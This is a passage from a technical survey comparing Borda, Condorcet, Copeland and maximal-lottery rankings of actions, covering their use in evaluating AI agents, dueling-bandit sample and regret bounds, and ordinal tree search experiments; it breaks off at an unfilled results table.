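Saari (1999), in *Explaining All Three-Alternative Voting Outcomes*, argues that when the Condorcet and Borda winners differ, we should doubt the Condorcet winner. In one of his elections, with 114 voters, A beats both B and C by 58 votes to 56, and B beats C by 72 to 42. A is the Condorcet winner, but B wins under Borda, with 128 pairwise votes in total to A's 116 and C's 98. A wins each of its comparisons by only 2 votes, while Borda also counts B's 30-vote margin over C.

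Saari traces the disagreement to a cycle hidden in the votes. Equal numbers of the ballots ABC, BCA and CAB produce such a cycle, and he thinks they should cancel out, as they do under Borda. In this election the cycle adds 10 votes to A's margin over B, B's over C and C's over A. Without it, B would beat A by 8. Saari objects that pairwise majorities lose the information that each voter has a consistent ranking.

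The same split applies to a, b and c. A cycle adds 1/6 to a's probability of beating b, which is 0.6. Without the cycle, b would beat a with probability 0.567. The cycle exists only because c is present, so someone who thinks c is irrelevant to the choice between a and b will see no reason to correct for it. Risse defended Condorcet's side against Saari in *Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet*. Saari answered in *Which is better* that the Borda count can also handle data that are themselves cyclic, because it turns a cycle into a tie.

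In *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice*, Nehring (2018) defines one option as ordinally dominating another if it beats the other by a majority and also does strictly better against every third option. A Borda winner is never ordinally dominated, because the dominating option would have a higher average win probability. A Condorcet winner is never dominated either, because no option beats it. Nehring proves that Borda is the only positional rule with this guarantee. Plurality, for example, lacks it. Suppose every voter ranks the same candidate second, and three other candidates fill the remaining places in every possible order equally often. The second-place candidate beats each of the others by two to one and dominates them all, but gets no first-place votes and so loses under plurality.

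The guarantee is weak, however. It doesn't settle the choice between a and b, because a beats b but b does better against c. It doesn't even rule out b when d is available, although d always gives a better outcome than b. The two are equally likely to beat a, so d does not do *strictly* better against every third action.

### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

The economist Kenneth Arrow proposed that the ranking of two candidates should depend only on how voters rank those two. This condition is called independence of irrelevant alternatives. In Arrow's framework the list of candidates is fixed, and only the ballots change. The example violates the condition in this form too. Keep three actions, but let c give 2.5 instead of 1. The outcomes of a and b are the same as before, yet b's score falls from 0.7 to 0.2, which puts it behind a's 0.6. (Action c now ranks first, with 0.7.)

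Other ranking rules share this failure with Borda. Arrow proved that with three or more candidates, no rule can turn every possible set of ballots into a ranking, satisfy independence, respect unanimous preferences and avoid giving one voter all the power. The theorem doesn't apply to average reward, because average reward uses more information than rankings. Here a averages 1.8 and b averages 2, whatever other actions are available, but comparing these averages is only valid if the sizes of the rewards are meaningful, not just their order.

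In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, Maskin (2024) argues that Arrow's condition is too strict. He considers an election in which 45% of voters rank the candidates xzy and 55% rank them yxz. For every 100 voters, x gets 145 Borda points, y gets 110 and z gets 45, so x wins. If the first group changes its ranking to xyz, y gets 155 points and x still gets 145, so y wins. No voter has changed their mind about whether x is better than y. But the first group originally ranked z between x and y, and Maskin thinks this is evidence that those voters strongly preferred x to y.

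His argument assumes an observer who can't tell the candidates apart in advance. Suppose a voter's satisfaction with the three candidates takes three different values, and each candidate is equally likely to have any of them. The gap between x and y is larger on average when z lies between them, because it is then the full distance from the highest value to the lowest rather than only part of it.

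Maskin therefore proposes a modified condition, under which the ranking of x and y must stay the same if every voter still ranks them in the same order and still has the same number of candidates between them. Borda meets this condition, because a voter with k candidates between x and y gives the one they prefer k + 1 more points than the other. Plurality violates it. Suppose 40% of voters rank Trump, Kasich, Rubio, 35% rank Kasich, Trump, Rubio, and 25% rank Rubio, Kasich, Trump. Trump wins under plurality, although 60% prefer Kasich to him. If the Rubio supporters move Rubio to last place, Kasich wins. Rubio was never between the other two on any ballot, before or after the move, so the modified condition requires Trump to stay ahead of Kasich. The condition thus rules out this kind of spoiler but still lets the result depend on strength of preference.

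Maskin proves that Borda is the only continuous ranking rule that satisfies the modified condition, works for all ballots, treats all voters equally and all candidates equally, responds positively to changes in a candidate's favour and meets a weak form of consistency. For three candidates, *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024) gives rules far from Borda that satisfy the modified condition and other sensible requirements. *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (2024) proves a version of Maskin's theorem for elections with more than three candidates and a finite number of voters.

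For actions, each joint trial can serve as a ballot. If c gives 1, its outcome lies between a's 0 and b's 2 in the trials where a gives 0. If c gives 2.5 instead, its outcome lies between b's 2 and a's 3 in the trials where a gives 3. The modified condition therefore allows the reversal, but Maskin's reason for allowing it may not apply to actions. If a designer added c to the set, c's outcome reflects the designer's choice and is poor evidence of how much worse 0 is than 2.

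### Duplicates and the opponent distribution

Unlike adding c or d, adding a duplicate introduces no new outcome, but it still changes the scores. With all four actions, a leads b by 0.6 to 0.467. One extra copy of c raises b's score to 0.6, which ties it with a, and a second copy puts b ahead by 0.68 to 0.6. b's score rises only because c makes up a larger share of its opponents.

A score with adjustable weights makes this easier to follow. Let $w_y$ be the weight on opponent y, with the weights adding up to 1 and an action's chance against itself set at 1/2:

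$$B_w(x) = \sum_y w_y\,P(x \succ y).$$

For a, b and c, the difference between the two leading actions is

$$B_w(a) - B_w(b) = 0.1\,w_a + 0.1\,w_b - 0.4\,w_c,$$

which is positive exactly when c has less than a fifth of the weight. Equal weights give c a third, so b leads. Duplicating either a or b reduces c's share. With four copies of b, each copy scores 0.58 and a leads with 0.6. Four copies of a also put a ahead, by 0.54 to 0.52, even though each copy scores less than the single a did.

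Nehring gives a similar example. Suppose 90% of voters prefer project b to project a. Someone then proposes nine slightly worse versions of a. Every voter prefers a to these versions and ranks them on the same side of b as a. Project a now has a Borda score of 0.91, and b has 0.90. The new versions have no chance of winning, and they seem to add no information about a and b.

Nehring proposes keeping the weighted average but choosing better weights. He also extends ordinal dominance to random mixtures of options, and shows that an option is undominated exactly when some set of weights gives it the highest score. Condorcet winners meet this condition because they rank first when all the weight is on the winner itself. The disagreement between Borda and Condorcet can therefore be stated as one about the opponent distribution.

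One of his proposals is to weight each action by its share of first places. In the set a, b, c, action a gives the best outcome 60% of the time and b the other 40%, so c gets no weight. The scores are 0.54 for a and 0.44 for b, and extra copies of c can't change them. A program given only duel results can't compute these weights.

The weights also change when preferences change, so a candidate can lose by becoming more popular. Suppose 52 voters rank xyz, 24 rank yzx and 24 rank zyx. With Nehring's weights, y beats x by 0.55 to 0.51. If the last 24 voters then move y up to first place, z loses all its weight and x beats y by 0.51 to 0.49. Nehring accepts this, arguing that the change also alters which comparisons are relevant. But it is a serious drawback for a program that updates its scores after every trial, since a better result for an action could lower its rank.

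### Sets of actions that a designer can and cannot change

In a board game, the rules determine the legal moves, so nobody can manipulate the ranking by adding a poor move. However, a Condorcet winner can still fail to rank first. Suppose a player can choose a move that wins 60% of games and loses the rest, a move that always draws, or one of two moves that always lose (many chess positions have far more). Against a losing move, the risky move scores 0.8, counting ties as half, and the drawing move scores 1. Their Borda scores are (0.6 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3 = 0.733 and (0.4 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.8. The drawing move ranks first, although the risky move is the Condorcet winner and earns more on average (0.6 points compared with 0.5) in a tournament that gives 1 point for a win and half a point for a draw.

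Fixed rules can also create duplicates. A chess player who promotes a pawn can choose among four pieces, and if the opponent captures the new piece at once, all four moves lead to the same position. Noughts and crosses has nine legal opening moves, but symmetry reduces them to three kinds, the centre, a corner and an edge. The centre is one of eight moves compared with a corner in the full list, but one of only two if a programmer merges the symmetrical moves.

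Programmers often make such choices. Dividing a steering angle into fifty steps instead of five creates many near-duplicates and gives the most weight to the most finely divided part of the range. Pruning has the opposite effect. Removing c from the set a, b, c puts a back in first place, and removing the two losing moves in the game example puts the risky move ahead by 0.6 to 0.4. Pruning may therefore improve the choice, but a programmer who prunes only to save time will be surprised when the remaining moves change order. Merging exact duplicates is easy to defend, but merging near-duplicates requires deciding how similar two actions must be to count as one. A similar issue arises for reward models trained on human comparisons, where the sampling of responses sets the weights.

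Strategic voting, one of the main objections to Borda in elections, has no direct counterpart here because an action can't misreport its outcomes. In Maskin's example of strategic voting, voters whose true ranking is xyz can make x win by pretending to rank y last. People who supply the comparisons or the options can still exploit the score. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, point out that a developer can easily crowd a leaderboard by releasing several variants of one language model.

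### Copeland scores and maximal lotteries

Choosing the action with the highest Copeland score and choosing from a maximal lottery both always select the Condorcet winner when there is one. An action's Copeland score is the number of opponents it beats with probability above one half, plus half a point for each opponent it ties with. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities for choosing among the actions, such that an action drawn from it wins at least half the time against any single action, counting ties as half a win.

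The rules differ most when there is a cycle. *Stochastic Choice and Dynamics based on Pairwise Comparisons* (Brandt, 2022) gives an example, with the actions renamed: x always beats y, y beats z with probability 2/3, and z beats x with probability 5/6.

| Action | Borda score | Copeland score | Probability in the maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6 | 3 | 1 |
| b | 0.467 | 1 | 0 |
| c | 0.133 | 0 | 0 |
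| d | 0.8 | 2 | 0 |
| x | 7/12 | 1 | 1/6 |
| y | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| z | 7/12 | 1 | 1/2 |

In the set a, b, c, d, both rules choose a, and they still do if any of the other actions are removed. They are this stable because they ignore the size of each advantage. If a's chance of giving 3 falls from 0.51 to 0.49, its Copeland score drops from 3 to 0 and its probability in the lottery drops from 1 to 0, but its Borda score only falls from 0.51 to 0.49.

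In the cycle, Copeland ties all three actions, although their records are very different. Adding a second copy of y breaks this tie, because x then beats two opponents and takes the lead. The same copy also breaks the Borda tie between x and z, giving x 0.72 and z 0.5. The maximal lottery divides y's probability of 1/3 between the two copies and leaves the probabilities of x and z unchanged. Brandt also notes that removing an action with zero probability never changes a maximal lottery.

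Nehring shows that the lottery is also a weighted Borda rule, with its own probabilities as the opponent weights. Every action with positive probability scores 1/2 under these weights. Action y has a higher probability than x, despite y's low Borda score, because y does well against z, the most heavily weighted opponent.

Random choice also avoids a conflict between axioms. According to *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023), no deterministic rule can satisfy both population consistency, which is close to Young's consistency axiom, and the requirement to elect Condorcet winners. Maximal lotteries satisfy both. However, they give each action a probability of being chosen, and an action with probability 0 may be nearly as good as the winner or hopeless, so a tree search program would still need a separate value estimate to guide its exploration.

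Small changes in the data can also have large effects. Khalaf and colleagues imagine three language models and two groups of users. English speakers prefer model 1 to models 2 and 3, and model 2 to model 3, each by 80% to 20%. Spanish speakers agree except that 80% prefer model 3 to model 1, which creates a cycle. Model 1 gets all the probability when 51% of users are English speakers, but if that share falls to 49%, models 1 and 3 get about 0.495 each. The same change raises model 3's Borda score only from 0.347 to 0.353, and the model stays in last place.

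Neither Borda nor Copeland is clearly better when judged by total utility. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) studies how far the winner's total utility can fall short of the best available. When voters' choices follow a standard random model, both rules have much better guarantees than plurality. When outcomes are instead measured by voters' distance from the winning candidate, Copeland has a better guarantee than Borda.

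### Voting rules for evaluating AI agents

Lanctot and colleagues tested these rules by ranking AI systems across many tasks. They treated each task as a voter that ranks the systems by their results, so scores from different tasks did not need to share a scale.

On their first two data sets, the choice of voting method hardly affected the top of the ranking. They compared eight game-playing programs on 54 Atari games, and all nine voting methods put Rainbow first. Borda and Copeland ranked all eight programs identically. Among 25 language models on the eight tasks of the AgentBench benchmark, GPT-4 was the Condorcet winner and came first under every method. A strong system that wins on most tasks usually has the highest average too, although reversals like the one between a and b are possible.

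The rules differed more on Diplomacy, a seven-player board game. The data covered 31,049 games among 52,958 people. The researchers ranked the players using most of the games, then counted how many of the 21 pairs of players in each remaining game finished in the opposite order to their ranking. They compared the voting rules with Elo, a chess rating system that predicts win probabilities from rating differences. Copeland made significantly fewer errors than Elo, and Borda made significantly more.

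This is weak evidence against the Borda score as an average of win probabilities. Lanctot and colleagues added up each player's points over all games, so a player who finished sixth in 100 games got 100 points, while one who won all ten of their games got 60. Dividing by the number of comparisons would remove the advantage of playing more games. That advantage may not explain the whole result, because approval voting, which gave a point to each of the top two or three players, also used totals and still beat Elo.

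The result also changed when Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2024) repeated the test in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* and made sure that every player in the test games also appeared in the training games. Copeland and Elo tied at 8.34 errors per game, compared with 10.5 for random guessing. The paper's new method, which adjusts the players' ratings to reduce disagreements with the observed results, made between 8.05 and 8.10 errors. Maximal lotteries required too much computation for so many players.

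The 2024 paper motivates the new method with an example of five votes, in which three rank the candidates C, A, B and two rank them A, B, C. C beats each rival by three votes to two, but A has the higher win rate, 7 out of 10 against 6 out of 10, and Elo ranks A first. The win probabilities are the same as in the set a, b, c, with C corresponding to a. The main version of the new method ranks C first, and the researchers prove that its best solution always gives a Condorcet winner the highest possible rating.

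In simulated tournaments among 20 agents, where many pairs never met, Borda, approval voting and maximal lotteries had the largest errors. The 2023 paper had recommended maximal lotteries because of the axioms they satisfy, but those axioms describe how a rule behaves with complete data. When at least 59% of the pairs were missing, the new method came closest to the true ranking. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses the new method to combine rankings from many games, treating each game as a voter.

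A contest for language-model agents, reported in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025), gave results similar to those of the Atari tests. Across all entries, Copeland and a repeated version of maximal lotteries agreed on a leading contender, but the agent ranked second by the lotteries was sixth under Copeland. When the six finalists played one another directly, both methods and Elo agreed on the top three.

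Khalaf and colleagues address the sensitivity of maximal lotteries by choosing probabilities that do as well as possible for the worst-served group of users. They tested this on votes grouped by language from LMArena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. The ordinary lottery put all the probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The robust version divided it among four models and had a higher win rate in its worst language. Adding weaker variants of an existing model also doesn't affect the robust version, so Nehring's nine inferior projects would not change its result.

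## How many comparisons are needed to estimate the score

To estimate the Borda score of an action *a*, a learner can duel it against uniformly random opponents and record 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, settling ties with a coin toss. Each result is an unbiased sample of the score, so the learner doesn't need to estimate each of *a*'s win probabilities separately, and a given accuracy takes about as many duels with a thousand possible opponents as with ten. Jamieson, Katariya and colleagues call this the Borda reduction in *Sparse Dueling Bandits* (2015), because it turns a dueling bandit into an ordinary one with rewards of 0 and 1.

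Suppose two actions have scores that differ by Δ, and each fights m duels of this kind. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent results is likely to stray from its expected value. Here it implies that the worse action has at most a chance of $e^{-m\Delta^2}$ of winning as many duels as the better one. Keeping that chance below δ takes

$$m = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

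duels for each action. In the earlier example, the drug scores 0.7, the mild remedy 0.65 and no treatment 0.15. With a 5% chance of error, separating the drug from the remedy takes about 1,200 duels each, while separating it from no treatment takes 10. Halving the gap quadruples the number of duels, because the random error in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of results.

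### Finding the best action

With n actions, the learner has to rule out every action except the best. Let Δ_i be the gap between action i's score and the highest score. Standard bandit algorithms that use the Borda reduction need about Σ 1/Δ_i² duels, multiplied by logarithmic factors. Jamieson and colleagues prove that no method can do much better without further assumptions. Their theorem covers matrices with at least four actions and all win probabilities between 3/8 and 5/8. A method that finds the Borda winner of any matrix with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is at most 0.15, needs on average at least

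$$\frac{1}{90}\,\ln\frac{1}{2\delta}\,\sum_{i}\frac{1}{\Delta_i^2}$$

duels, with the sum running over all actions except the best.

The proof takes a losing action b and raises its win probabilities against every action except the current winner, just enough to make b the best. A reliable method must give different answers for the original and altered matrices, but only duels involving b can distinguish them. Each altered probability changes by only about Δ_b, so a single duel is weak evidence, and the method needs on the order of 1/Δ_b² duels involving b. The theorem establishes how the number of duels grows but doesn't determine the exact number needed. For a gap of 0.05 and a 5% chance of error, it requires about 10 duels per action, while Hoeffding's inequality shows that 1,200 are enough for a pair.

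Finding the Borda winner can take far fewer duels than finding the Condorcet winner. In an example from Jamieson and colleagues, one action is the Condorcet winner because it beats every other with probability 0.51. A second action loses to it with probability 0.51 but always beats the rest. With ten actions, the first has a Borda score of 0.51 and the second has 0.94, so about 16 duels each are enough to separate them. Confirming that the first action beats even one opponent more than half the time takes about 15,000 duels.

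The sum of 1/Δ_i² depends on the size of each gap but not on which opponents produce it. Suppose the top two of 101 actions are equally likely to beat every opponent except one, against which their win probabilities differ by 0.2. Their Borda scores then differ by 0.002, and separating them with random opponents takes about 750,000 duels each. Dueling each of them 75 times against each of the other 99 actions takes about 7,400 duels per action and should reveal the difference, although ruling out chance differences among 99 opponents takes a few times as many duels.

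This shortcut requires assuming that the difference is concentrated in this way, because many tiny differences against the other opponents could add up to more than 0.2 in the opposite direction. Jamieson and colleagues make this assumption explicit. Their algorithm, SECS, drops an action if a rival is clearly ahead on the few opponents where the two actions' records differ most. Its guarantee requires the remaining differences to be small compared with that lead. In one family of matrices, SECS reduces the number of duels from order n² to order n log n.

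They also tested SECS on two web-search data sets, where the actions were ways of ranking documents. It needed as few as half the duels that the Borda reduction did, and it never chose the wrong winner. These savings are encouraging, but the theorem doesn't guarantee them, because the researchers used a looser threshold than it allows. They also removed one action from the larger data set because its score was too close to the winner's and its results didn't fit their model.

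### Ranking all the actions

A full ranking takes more duels because the learner must separate each action from its nearest neighbours, not just from the winner. *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (Heckel, Shah and colleagues, 2016) gives an algorithm for this and for finding the top k actions. In each round, every action without a settled place duels a random opponent, and it stops once its record places it with enough confidence. The number of duels is within logarithmic factors of a lower bound that assumes win probabilities between 3/8 and 5/8, as the bound from Jamieson and colleagues does.

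A learner can save duels by stopping early on actions that are easy to place. Suppose ten actions have scores spaced 0.05 apart, and the learner wants the best one. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a learner that stops early on easy actions needs about 1,000 duels, while one that gives every action the same number needs about 4,000. With n actions whose scores are 1/n apart, these totals grow as n² and n³, respectively.

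Many ranking methods assume that each action has a hidden strength and that win probabilities depend only on the difference in strength, as in the Bradley–Terry model. This assumption reduces the unknowns from n(n−1)/2 probabilities to n strengths, but Heckel and colleagues prove that it reduces the number of duels needed by at most a logarithmic factor if all win probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. Two actions of similar strength have similar chances of winning against every opponent, so no choice of opponent makes them easy to tell apart.

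The assumption does help when the stronger action almost always wins. Ranking is then like sorting a list, which takes on the order of n log n comparisons. The algorithm needs on the order of n² log n because it picks opponents at random, and most of them are too strong or too weak to help place an action. For 1,000 actions, sorting takes roughly 10,000 comparisons, while the algorithm takes several million.

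An algorithm that relies on a model can also perform badly when the model is wrong. Heckel and colleagues took a Bradley–Terry matrix for ten actions and replaced some of its entries with random numbers. Two algorithms designed for such models then needed many more duels and often chose the wrong winner, while the algorithm based on Borda scores kept working. The researchers acknowledge that neither was designed for such data, but a designer can rarely be sure that real preferences fit the model.

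### Errors in the votes

Apart from sampling error, some duel results may be recorded wrongly. If an error reverses each result with probability q, an action's expected score becomes q + (1 − 2q)B(a). For q below one half, the ranking stays the same but the gaps between scores shrink. With q = 0.1, every gap shrinks by a fifth, so the learner needs about 56% more duels. Win probabilities above one half also stay above one half, so this kind of error gives no reason to prefer Borda to majority rule.

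Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, study errors that do affect the two differently. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit that decides which organisations receive donated food. They collected about 100 pairwise choices from each participating donor, recipient, volunteer and employee, and trained a model of each person's preferences. For each new donation, the models predict how everyone would rank hundreds of possible recipients, and a voting rule combines the predictions.

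In their model of the errors, the more pairs a predicted ranking reverses, the less likely it is. Candidates next to each other on a ballot therefore change places much more often than candidates far apart. Kahng and colleagues prove that if two candidates' average Borda points differ by enough, the chance that the predictions reverse their order falls exponentially with the number of voters. They also prove that rules based on pairwise majorities, such as Copeland's, have no such guarantee.

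Suppose 60% of voters rank x just above y, and 40% rank y far above x. If the predictions reverse a quarter of the close pairs and none of the distant ones, x's support falls from 60% to 45%, and adding voters doesn't correct the error. The Borda count takes the distances into account, so it places y ahead with or without these errors.

The guarantee requires a minimum gap because errors can also shift Borda points systematically. For example, errors can only move a voter's first choice down, so its predicted points are too low on average. The theorem also doesn't show whether Borda's ranking is the right one to preserve, since even a rule that always returned the same list would be perfectly robust.

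### Why regret is harder than identification

So far, we have counted every duel equally. But a search engine that tests ranking methods on its users loses more by showing bad results than good ones, and regret measures that loss. If the learner picks x and y in a round, its regret is B(a\*) − (B(x) + B(y))/2, where a\* is the action with the highest score. The goal is to minimize total regret over T rounds.

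Dueling the best action against itself gives zero regret, but as Busa-Fekete and colleagues note, the learner gathers no information by doing so. The result is a coin toss whatever the action's score. In an ordinary bandit, however, each trial of the best action both earns its reward and improves the estimate of its value.

Duels between good actions may not help either. *Adversarial Dueling Bandits* (Saha, Koren and Mansour, 2020) gives an example with n actions, half of them strong and half weak. Actions in the same half are evenly matched, and strong actions beat weak ones 90% of the time, so strong actions score about 0.7 and weak ones about 0.3. One strong action has a slightly higher score than the rest because it beats weak ones with probability 0.9 + ε. The learner can find it only by dueling strong actions against weak ones, and each such duel adds about 0.2 to its regret.

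Finding the best action takes about 1/ε² such duels for each strong action, or n/ε² in total, up to a constant. A learner that settles for another strong action instead loses about εT over all rounds. The worst case for the learner is the one where these two costs are equal. That happens when ε is about (n/T)^{1/3}, and the regret is then on the order of

$$n^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}.$$

With n actions and T rounds, ordinary bandits allow regret on the order of √(nT), while regret measured by Borda score is on the order of n^(1/3)T^(2/3). For ten actions and a million rounds, ignoring constants, that is about 3,200 for ordinary bandits and 21,500 for Borda regret.

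Saha and colleagues also give an algorithm, Dueling-EXP3, that nearly achieves this rate even if preferences change arbitrarily between rounds. It draws both actions from the same distribution, which favours actions with high estimated scores but gives every action a minimum probability. Because opponents are no longer drawn uniformly, it divides each win by the probabilities of choosing the two actions, which keeps the estimates unbiased. Its expected regret is at most 6(n ln n)^{1/3}T^{2/3}. In the example with ten actions, this bound is about 171,000 after a million rounds, or 0.17 per round, which is still a weak guarantee.

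The lower bound applies to stable preferences too, because the hard case uses a single fixed matrix. However, the T^{2/3} rate describes the worst matrix for each T. For a given matrix whose best action leads by Δ, the learner can eventually identify that action and stop exploring. A second algorithm from Saha and colleagues duels random pairs until one action is clearly ahead, then plays that action against itself. Its regret is on the order of (n/Δ²) ln(nT), and they prove a lower bound of order n/Δ². The corresponding rate for ordinary bandits is n/Δ, which is 20 times lower when the gap is 0.05. With only two actions, this disadvantage disappears because the one informative duel adds only Δ/2 to the regret.

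### Which regret bounds match

Later papers extend these results to other settings. In *Adversarial Multi-dueling Bandits* (2024), the learner picks two or more actions and sees only which one wins. In *Borda Regret Minimization for Generalized Linear Dueling Bandits* (2023), win probabilities depend on d known features. *GL-LowPopArt* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2026) also uses features, but assumes that a low-rank matrix determines how they interact. Akash and colleagues give a single algorithm for stable and changing preferences, which starts by assuming stability and switches permanently to a more cautious method if the results drift.

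| Source and setting | Upper bound on regret | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Saha and colleagues, changing preferences | (n ln n)^{1/3} T^{2/3} | n^{1/3} T^{2/3} |
| *Adversarial Multi-dueling Bandits*, changing preferences | (n ln n)^{1/3} T^{2/3} | n^{1/3} T^{2/3} |
| *Borda Regret Minimization for Generalized Linear Dueling Bandits*, stable preferences | d^{2/3} T^{2/3}, up to logarithms | d^{2/3} T^{2/3} |
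| Lee and colleagues, stable preferences | T^{2/3}, times a factor that depends on the features | None for regret |
| Akash and colleagues, changing preferences | n√(T ln nT) + (n ln n)^{1/3} T^{2/3} | n^{1/3} T^{2/3} |
| Akash and colleagues, stable preferences | n² ln nT + n ln² T + Σ n ln(nT)/Δ_i² | Σ ln T/Δ_i² |

The first three pairs of bounds match up to logarithmic factors, so comparing more than two actions at once doesn't improve the rate. Lee and colleagues improve on earlier methods that ignore the low-rank structure. Their lower bound is on the error in the estimated matrix, so it doesn't show whether their regret bound is the best possible.

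For changing preferences, the bounds from Akash and colleagues match only when the number of rounds T is greater than n⁴, ignoring logarithms, because the extra term n√T is then smaller than n^{1/3}T^{2/3}. This threshold is 10,000 rounds for ten actions and 100 million for a hundred.

For stable preferences, their upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of about n. With ten actions, gaps of 0.1 and a million rounds, the sum in the upper bound is about 145,000 and the lower bound is about 12,400, before constants. Akash and colleagues say their algorithm reaches the lower rate asymptotically, but their theorem doesn't support this. Besides the extra factor of n, the upper bound includes the term n ln² T, which comes from continual checks for drift and eventually outgrows any multiple of ln T. For pairs, the 2020 algorithm for a fixed gap has a better guarantee, because n/Δ² for the smallest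 gap is never larger than the sum of n/Δ_i² over all gaps. The 2026 algorithm's advantage is that it also has a guarantee when preferences change arbitrarily.

### Stored outcomes

A learner that stores outcomes can compare each new trial with all earlier trials of the other actions, but these comparisons are not independent because many share the same outcome. Suppose n actions have the same continuous distribution of outcomes, and each has m trials. Pairing the trials at random for duels gives each estimated score a variance of 1/(4m), while comparing all stored outcomes gives n/(12m(n−1)). Storing outcomes therefore reduces the number of trials needed for a given variance by a third with two actions, and by almost two thirds with many. The reduction is larger if outcomes vary little. If every action always gives the same result, one trial of each determines all the scores exactly.

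Storing outcomes also means that trying the best action is no longer uninformative, because each trial adds to its record. Joppen and Fürnkranz use this in O-UCB, the bandit algorithm behind their tree search. It always tries the action with the highest value of

$$\hat B(a) + 2C\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{t_a}},$$

where t is the number of trials so far, t_a the number of trials of a, and C a constant that controls exploration. They state that the expected regret is at most on the order of Σ ln t/Δ_i, the same rate as for ordinary bandits. Their paper doesn't include the proof, only a link to it, and an attempt to open that link failed.

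Any such proof is difficult because the bonus depends only on how often the learner has tried a, while the error in the estimate of B(a) also depends on the records of all the other actions. In an ordinary bandit, the learner needs to try a poor action only enough times to show that it is poor, but here that action's record also affects the ranking of the good actions.

A variation on an earlier example shows that this can break the stated bound. Action a gives 3 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, and b always gives 2. Action c gives 1 with probability 0.45 and −1 otherwise. The Borda scores are 0.71 for a, 0.70 for b and 0.09 for c. But if more than half of c's recorded outcomes are 1, b appears better than a, even if the learner knows the distributions of a and b perfectly.

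O-UCB rarely tries c, because c's score is low. With the common setting C = 1/√2, it tries c only about 150 times in the first million trials. The chance that more than half of those outcomes are 1 is roughly one in ten, and in that case O-UCB chooses b most of the time. This mistake can last very long, because c's trials grow only with the logarithm of t and take about a trillion trials in total to double to 300. The chance of such a mistake shrinks roughly as t^{−0.06}, so expected regret grows at least roughly as t^{0.94}, much faster than ln t. A larger C doesn't solve the problem in general, because the same problem occurs when c's probability is closer to one half. The theorem therefore appears to be false as stated for three or more actions.

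No reliable algorithm could achieve the 1/Δ rate in this example. Only trials of c can show whether a or b is better, and each adds about 0.6 to the regret. If a leads b by Δ, c's probability is 5Δ below one half, so detecting the difference takes on the order of 1/Δ² trials of c. Storing outcomes reduces the number of trials, but the learner still has to try bad actions to rank the good ones.

In *Dueling Bandits with Qualitative Feedback*, Xu, Honda and Sugiyama (2018) had already addressed this with Borda-UCB, an algorithm for stored outcomes. It adds the average uncertainty about the other actions to each action's own uncertainty. If the action with the highest resulting value is among the most tried, the algorithm tries it. Otherwise, it tries every action that isn't among the most tried. In the example, c's record would therefore keep growing while the choice between a and b was still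 in doubt. Xu and colleagues prove that Borda-UCB's regret grows logarithmically.

They also studied Thompson Borda sampling, which draws a plausible outcome distribution for each action from the data and tries the action with the highest Borda score under those draws. It performed well in most of their experiments, but they prove that its regret can grow as a power of T in a case with three actions, two of which have known distributions. In a further experiment, regret grew the same way when those two distributions were also unknown. So good average results, such as those of O-UCB in simulations of 500 trials, don't rule out this kind of failure.

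These bounds assume that each action's distribution of outcomes stays the same. In tree search it changes because the program gets better at choosing later moves, so the outcomes it stored earlier came from weaker play.

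## Experiments with the score in games, bandits and reinforcement learning

Joppen and Fürnkranz turned to the Borda score because of a known weakness of standard tree search, which some researchers call cowardly play. Suppose a character in a platform game can jump over a deadly gap or stand still. Jumping usually leads to a better position, but the few attempts that end in death pull its average reward below the steady, mediocre reward of standing still. The program therefore stands still and never reaches the goal. If it instead ranks the two actions by how often each does better, it jumps whenever a jump succeeds more than half the time. Joppen and Fürnkranz concede in the 2021 paper that the example can be reversed, so that ranking by average reward gives the right action and ranking by Borda score gives the wrong one.

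### Ordinal tree search, step by step

An earlier program, described in *Preference-Based Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2018), also used no numerical rewards and put a dueling bandit at each position. It has to follow both actions in each duel, so each iteration branches at every position. When standard search would follow a path of five positions and play out one game, this program visits 31 positions and plays out 16 games.

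Joppen and Fürnkranz avoid the branching by comparing each new outcome with stored ones. Their program follows the usual four steps of tree search and uses the Borda score in the selection step. It can't compute the score until every action has at least one outcome, so at each position it first tries any action it has never tried there. When a playout ends, the program records the outcome at each position on the path, under the action it took there, and updates the win probabilities and Borda scores at those positions.

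Most of the extra computation is in updating the scores. A new outcome for one action changes every action's score at that position, because each score depends on comparisons with the other actions. With five actions, the program updates four win probabilities and five scores, whereas standard search updates one average. To save time, the program keeps a running count of how many of each action's outcomes were worse than each outcome level. The earlier figure of 3 to 20 times the computation needed for an average covers only this update, and it depends on the number of actions and outcome levels. According to the 2021 paper, the whole program slows down much less, because simulating the game takes most of the time.

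### Seven video games

Joppen and Fürnkranz tested the program in a framework of small video games that comes with a simulator for trying out moves. They played the games and selected seven that they thought tree search could solve. Each program had a budget of 250, 500, 1,000 or 10,000 simulator calls, which makes 28 combinations of game and budget. Because the budget counts calls instead of seconds, the comparison doesn't include the extra computing time that the Borda score needs.

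The experiments compared ordinal search with five other programs: standard search, a normalised version of it, the preference-based program, MIXMAX and YOLOBOT. The normalised version rescales rewards to the range seen at each position. MIXMAX gives a quarter of the weight to the best outcome an action has produced and the rest to its average. YOLOBOT is a specialised program that had won several competitions in the framework. The five tree searches each had 36 settings (nine amounts of exploration and four limits on the length of random play), and each setting played 40 games per combination.

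The programs had to win first and collect points second. A program's place in each combination depended on its win rate, with its average game score as the tie-breaker. The average places were:

| Program | 2019 paper | 2021 paper |
|---|---|---|
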